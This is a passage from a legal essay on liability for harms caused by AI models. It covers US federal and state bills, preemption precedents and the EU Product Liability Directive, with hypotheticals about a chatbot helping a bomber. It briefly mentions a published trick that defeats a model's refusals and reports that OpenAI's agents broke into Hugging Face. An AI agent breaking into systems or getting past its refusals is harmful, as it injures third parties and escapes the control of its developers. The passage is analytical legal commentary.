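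The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on June 12, 2025, and it appears to have gone no further as of December 2026. It was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025. Like all pending bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Immunity for following a safety plan

Illinois considered protecting developers from liability for much larger disasters. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would exempt developers that met certain conditions from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

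To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report summarizing its risk assessments. Unlike the RISE Act, SB 3444 would also require it to have "adhered to" the protocol before releasing the model. A company that promised to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, then skipped the tests, would lose its protection. But the bill would require adherence only until release, so a developer that later neglected the monitoring described in its protocol might stay immune.

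The bill also offers ways around this condition. The requirements don't apply if the developer reasonably expects a model not to differ materially in capability or risk from one it has already evaluated. A developer that has a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill would treat that developer as having complied, so a plaintiff who proved that it had ignored its own protocol might still lose.

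The size threshold would produce strange results. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that seriously injured 99 people, with losses averaging $2 million each, a careless developer could owe up to $198 million, but if the weapon injured one more person, the developer could owe nothing. The criminal conduct provision is also odd, because Ramakrishnan would use a very similar test to make it easier to hold developers liable.

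OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a shift from mainly opposing restrictive bills. The official record, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the bill never left committee in the spring session. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits. Private individuals can't sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and may be able to use an audit as evidence, so the law doesn't give developers immunity.

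Early versions of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers protection in injury suits if private organizations approved by the state certified their AI models. A certifier could check whether a model follows its rules, which publication alone does not require. But developers would choose and pay the certifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, raised this concern about a different proposal, the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), he predicts that auditors who need no license will compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Lenient auditors would be even more attractive if their certificates also protected developers from lawsuits.

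### Bills that would increase liability

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), introduced in the Senate on September 29, 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, developers would be liable for negligent design, including inadequate training, testing or fine-tuning, and for inadequate instructions or warnings. They would also be strictly liable for defective systems. Digital Policy Alert also reports that the bill targets terms of service that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

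Under this bill, the patient with the wrong dose could sue the developer without first establishing that a model is a product. Publishing the rule about uncertainty would not give the developer immunity. The rule and the tests of how well the model followed it would be evidence about the design. A deployer who substantially modified or misused the product could become liable, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937*. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

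A similar bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (SB 3502, 2026), would let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. It would also treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer made a material and substantial change to the product. The bill has been introduced but not enacted.

Two more federal proposals followed in the fall of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The passer-by is such a third party, but how much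 the bill would help her depends on what she would still have to prove.

### Whether federal law would override injury claims

Most claims an injured person can bring against a developer rest on state law. Congress can override (or "preempt") state law, and the federal AI bills differ greatly in how far they would go. The RISE Act would expressly bar the state-law claims covered by its immunity. The AI LEAD Act would override conflicting state laws but allow stronger state protections.

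Other bills are mainly about preventing catastrophes. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposal the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall as written.

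Under the June wording, ordinary negligence law should remain in force because it applies to everyone and doesn't target AI. California's AB 316 is more likely to be overridden because it applies specifically to defendants who developed, modified or used AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Such a duty could give victims a national standard to rely on, or replace a stricter state one, depending on who could enforce it.

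Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override.

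The draft apparently would not affect ordinary injury claims. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Judges develop common law through their decisions, and it includes most of negligence and product liability, so the passer-by could still seek damages. Cimino's statement leaves unclear whether she could still rely on AB 316, which is a statute. He also said that Anthropic would revise the wording on preemption.

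Cimino compared the proposed preemption to federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but those two sets of rules have had opposite effects on injured people's lawsuits. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during heart surgery. The Court held that federal approval of the device barred the claims, because a state's common-law duties counted as "requirements" that differed from the federal ones. If Congress overrode state "requirements" for AI without clearly preserving injury claims, developers would cite *Riegel* to argue that those claims were barred too.

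Even a clause that preserves those claims may not protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Under federal law, meeting a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Court still rejected her claim because it conflicted with a federal plan to let manufacturers choose among several restraints. Anthropic's draft leaves less room for such a conflict because, as Hashim complains, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. A developer would therefore have trouble finding a federal standard that a jury's verdict contradicted.

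Hashim reports that the draft would still stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A court could make a developer pay the victims of a biological attack, but it might be unable to keep the model off the market to prevent another attack.

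## Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Its definition of a product includes software, so injured people will no longer need to argue about whether software is a product. The directive covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from December 9.

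Older products stay under a directive from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A model released in November 2026 could therefore remain under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028, unless its developer has substantially modified it by then. Retraining the model on a looser specification might count as a substantial modification, but only if it increased the risk and changed the model's performance or purpose in a way that the developer's initial risk assessment had not foreseen.

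Suppose, then, that the developer releases its model in January 2027 and the bomb goes off in Munich that summer.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive binds governments, and injured people usually rely on the national law that implements it. All 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass such a law. Less than four months before that deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

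Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, and the law takes effect on December 9 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is likely to be late. As of December 4, its government had still not submitted a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

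### Whether a chatbot's answer counts

The European Union adopted its *Directive on liability for defective products* in 2024. According to its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the articles, software is a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. But information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book.

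The developer would argue that the bomb calculation is information. It could cite *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), in which a newspaper column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

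The passer-by could reply that a newspaper only carries its columns, whereas a model generates its answers when it runs, and the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Her argument seems stronger, because a chatbot does little except answer, so excluding its answers would leave little about it for the directive to cover. No court has decided this question.

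### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular victim expected. They don't have to sort defects into the American categories, so the passer-by doesn't need to prove that the specification was a blueprint.

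The specification would still matter, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents its product. A published rule against helping with bombs is fairly good evidence that people are entitled to expect a refusal. A developer would find it much harder to use its specification to lower expectations. The European Union warns in the recitals that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec is a disclosure of this kind, and a court could still decide that the public was entitled to a refusal. A competitor with no published rule on bombs would face much the same expectations, so developers would gain less by keeping their rules vague.

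Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behavior of children. This easily covers a distressed teenager who ignores the terms of use, but not a bomber, as the developer would argue. However, the recitals treat a product as defective if a security flaw makes it less safe than the public may expect, even though it takes a criminal to exploit the flaw. A weak refusal mechanism seems similar to such a flaw. If the specification included a worked example about a bomb, it would again show that the developer foresaw the request.

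The developer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the model learned the harmful behavior after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. This limits the autonomy defense about as much as California's AB 316 does.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defense fails if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still under the manufacturer's control. Suppose researchers publish a trick in March that defeats the model's refusals. In April the developer adds a rule against the trick to the specification, but it still has not trained the model on that rule when the bomber uses the trick in June. The developer cannot defend itself by saying that the model was safe in January, and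 the April rule shows that it knew of the problem. OpenAI writes parts of the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models, so a delay this long is realistic.

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a stricter rule for a newer model does not by itself prove that the earlier model was defective. But the directive has no equivalent of the American rule that keeps later safety measures out of evidence.

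### Obtaining the developer's records

Litigants in many European countries have traditionally had limited means of getting documents from the other side. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court to order disclosure. The passer-by might meet this standard with the bomber's chat log and the published rule that the model broke. She would then ask for the guidance given to human raters, the test results for that rule and the drafts of the specification.

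The court can order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets. It can protect them by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing. A developer with secret rater guidance therefore has a good argument for keeping the guidance confidential, but a weaker one for withholding it.

Under the recitals, a defendant may also have to create documents by compiling what it already has, such as a table of how often the model broke each rule. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order this. Finland's draft would let courts decide how a party presents existing evidence, but would not let them require new material or fine a party that refuses. A claimant might therefore get the table in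 Denmark but not in Finland.

Reed Smith notes that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. OpenAI's legal department gives input on the Model Spec, so a European claimant might be able to obtain comments that an American court would keep confidential. A comment that a rule would probably fail in long conversations could help the claimant more than the published text.

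### When courts presume a defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 10 lightens this burden with presumptions, which the defendant may rebut. If a developer fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A chatbot that hid that it was an AI would violate Article 50 of the AI Act, but the presumption would not apply in a bombing case because legislators did not write that duty to prevent bombings. Violating a specification does not create the presumption either, as with the similar American rule on safety statutes.

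An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, such as a bottle exploding in someone's hand, is another ground for presuming a defect. This is close to the rule Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. A specification could help show that the malfunction was obvious, especially if it includes a nearly identical request as an example of what to refuse. But the recitals explaining this presumption limit foreseeable use to the product's intended use, its ordinary use, and use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The word "lawful" would be an obstacle for the passer-by, but not for the parents of a suicidal teenager.

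The presumption for technical complexity may be the most useful one against AI developers. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both after disclosure, the court must presume what she cannot fully prove once she shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. Suppose a country normally requires a high degree of probability, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that the defect caused a death. The family would ordinarily lose. Under this presumption, it should win if the judge takes "likely", which the directive doesn't define, to mean more likely than not, and the developer doesn't rebut the presumption. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the duty of member states to apply the same level of protection.

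Courts also presume causation when a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. They are supposed to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are still few about chatbots.

### Contracts, criminals and careless victims

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A developer could not limit or avoid this liability through its terms of use, and a member state could not grant immunity from these claims in return for a published specification, as the RISE Act would.

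A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either. Under the directive, the passer-by can recover her full damages from the developer, provided that the model was defective and the defect helped cause her injury. If each party instead owed only its own share and the penniless bomber were 70% to blame, she would again go without 70% of her damages.

She could also sue the deployer for the whole sum. A business that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, and the developer is liable too, as the maker of a component, the model. The developer can avoid liability if the defect is attributable to the design of the deployer's product or to the deployer's instructions. The chain of command would again be useful evidence, because it records which settings the deployer could change. If the developer is American, the victim may also be able to sue its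 importer or authorized representative in the EU.

The court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. A developer could argue this against an adult who was hurt after working hard to defeat the model's safeguards, but not against a passer-by who was not at fault.

Manufacturers are also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible while they controlled the product. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. A developer's written rule against helping with bombs shows that it knew of the danger, but the developer might still prove that nobody could have discovered a particular way around the rule. Freeman and colleagues list Germany among the countries keeping this defense, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

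### Could following a specification be a defense?

A manufacturer is exempt if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Under the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect, so obeying the law in general is not enough.

If a statute required chatbots never to end a conversation with a suicidal user, and a model kept one going for hours with terrible results, the developer could argue that the law left it no choice. If the instruction appeared only in the developer's own specification, the developer would have chosen the rule and could have changed it. Perfect compliance with a voluntary specification therefore should not establish the defense on its own. In a case like the Raines', compliance could even help the claimant by showing that the developer intended the dangerous behavior.

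The 1985 directive referred to "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities", and a developer might argue that "legal requirements" is broader. It would still struggle to show that the phrase covers a document that it wrote and can revise. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat more likely to qualify, but developers may comply with the AI Act by other means.

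A specification could qualify indirectly as a legal requirement if a regulator ordered the developer to apply one of its rules. The order would be the requirement, and the developer would have to show that obeying it caused the defect. If the developer could have complied safely but chose a dangerous way to do so, the defense should fail.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. Someone who had a psychotic episode caused by a chatbot could therefore claim compensation without any bodily injury. National law determines whether victims can also be compensated for pain and suffering.

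Strict liability in the EU does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy, so it would not apply to Moffatt's airfare, the $900 camera or Mobley's rejected applications. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. Claims cannot cover property used only for work, or data used even partly for work. A family can claim the cost of restoring photographs if an AI agent deletes the only copy, but a baker whose business accounts it deletes has to rely on some other law.

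The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a model released this way into a paid app, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who made it are not. The directive does not cover a model that its developer has neither put on the EU market nor used commercially in the EU, so it would not apply to an accident while such a model is being tested.

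### The withdrawn directive on fault

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims by businesses and claims for financial loss where that law allowed them.

Suppose an AI agent knocks a company's online shop offline for a week. To prove fault, the company would have had to show that the developer breached a duty of care, set by EU or national law, that was meant to prevent such damage. It would also have had to show that the agent's output caused the loss and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced that output. The court would then have presumed that the breach had caused the output. This link is the hardest part to prove because it depends on what happened inside the model. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the presumption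 would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

Under the proposal, a breach of the company's specification would not have been enough to establish fault, because a company's own rules are not duties set by law. The breach could still have been evidence of carelessness under a country's general negligence rules. The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure, but only about high-risk systems, which would have excluded most ordinary chatbots.

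In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The European Parliament debated the withdrawal again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Her comparison is a little out of date, because the new Product Liability Directive will treat a defective model much as it treats a defective charger. Her proposal to cover testing and development would go further than the directive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman floated liability rules for companies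 whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The directive would be little help to Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents were experimental.

Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But that act relies mainly on regulators and fines, which do not compensate the shop's owner.

The case for leaving fault to national law is stronger. Every member state already has rules on carelessness, and the new directive makes claims for the most serious injuries easier to prove. A special law for AI could also treat two victims of the same loss differently because software hurt one and a human employee hurt the other.

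National laws differ most on the losses that the directive leaves out. French law can compensate a business for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German tort law usually does not. The withdrawn proposal would have left that difference in place because it dealt with evidence, not with which losses count. A shop in Munich might still have had no claim for a loss that a shop in Lyon could recover. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. To close those gaps for financial losses, a replacement would have to go further than the 2022 text and decide who can recover them.
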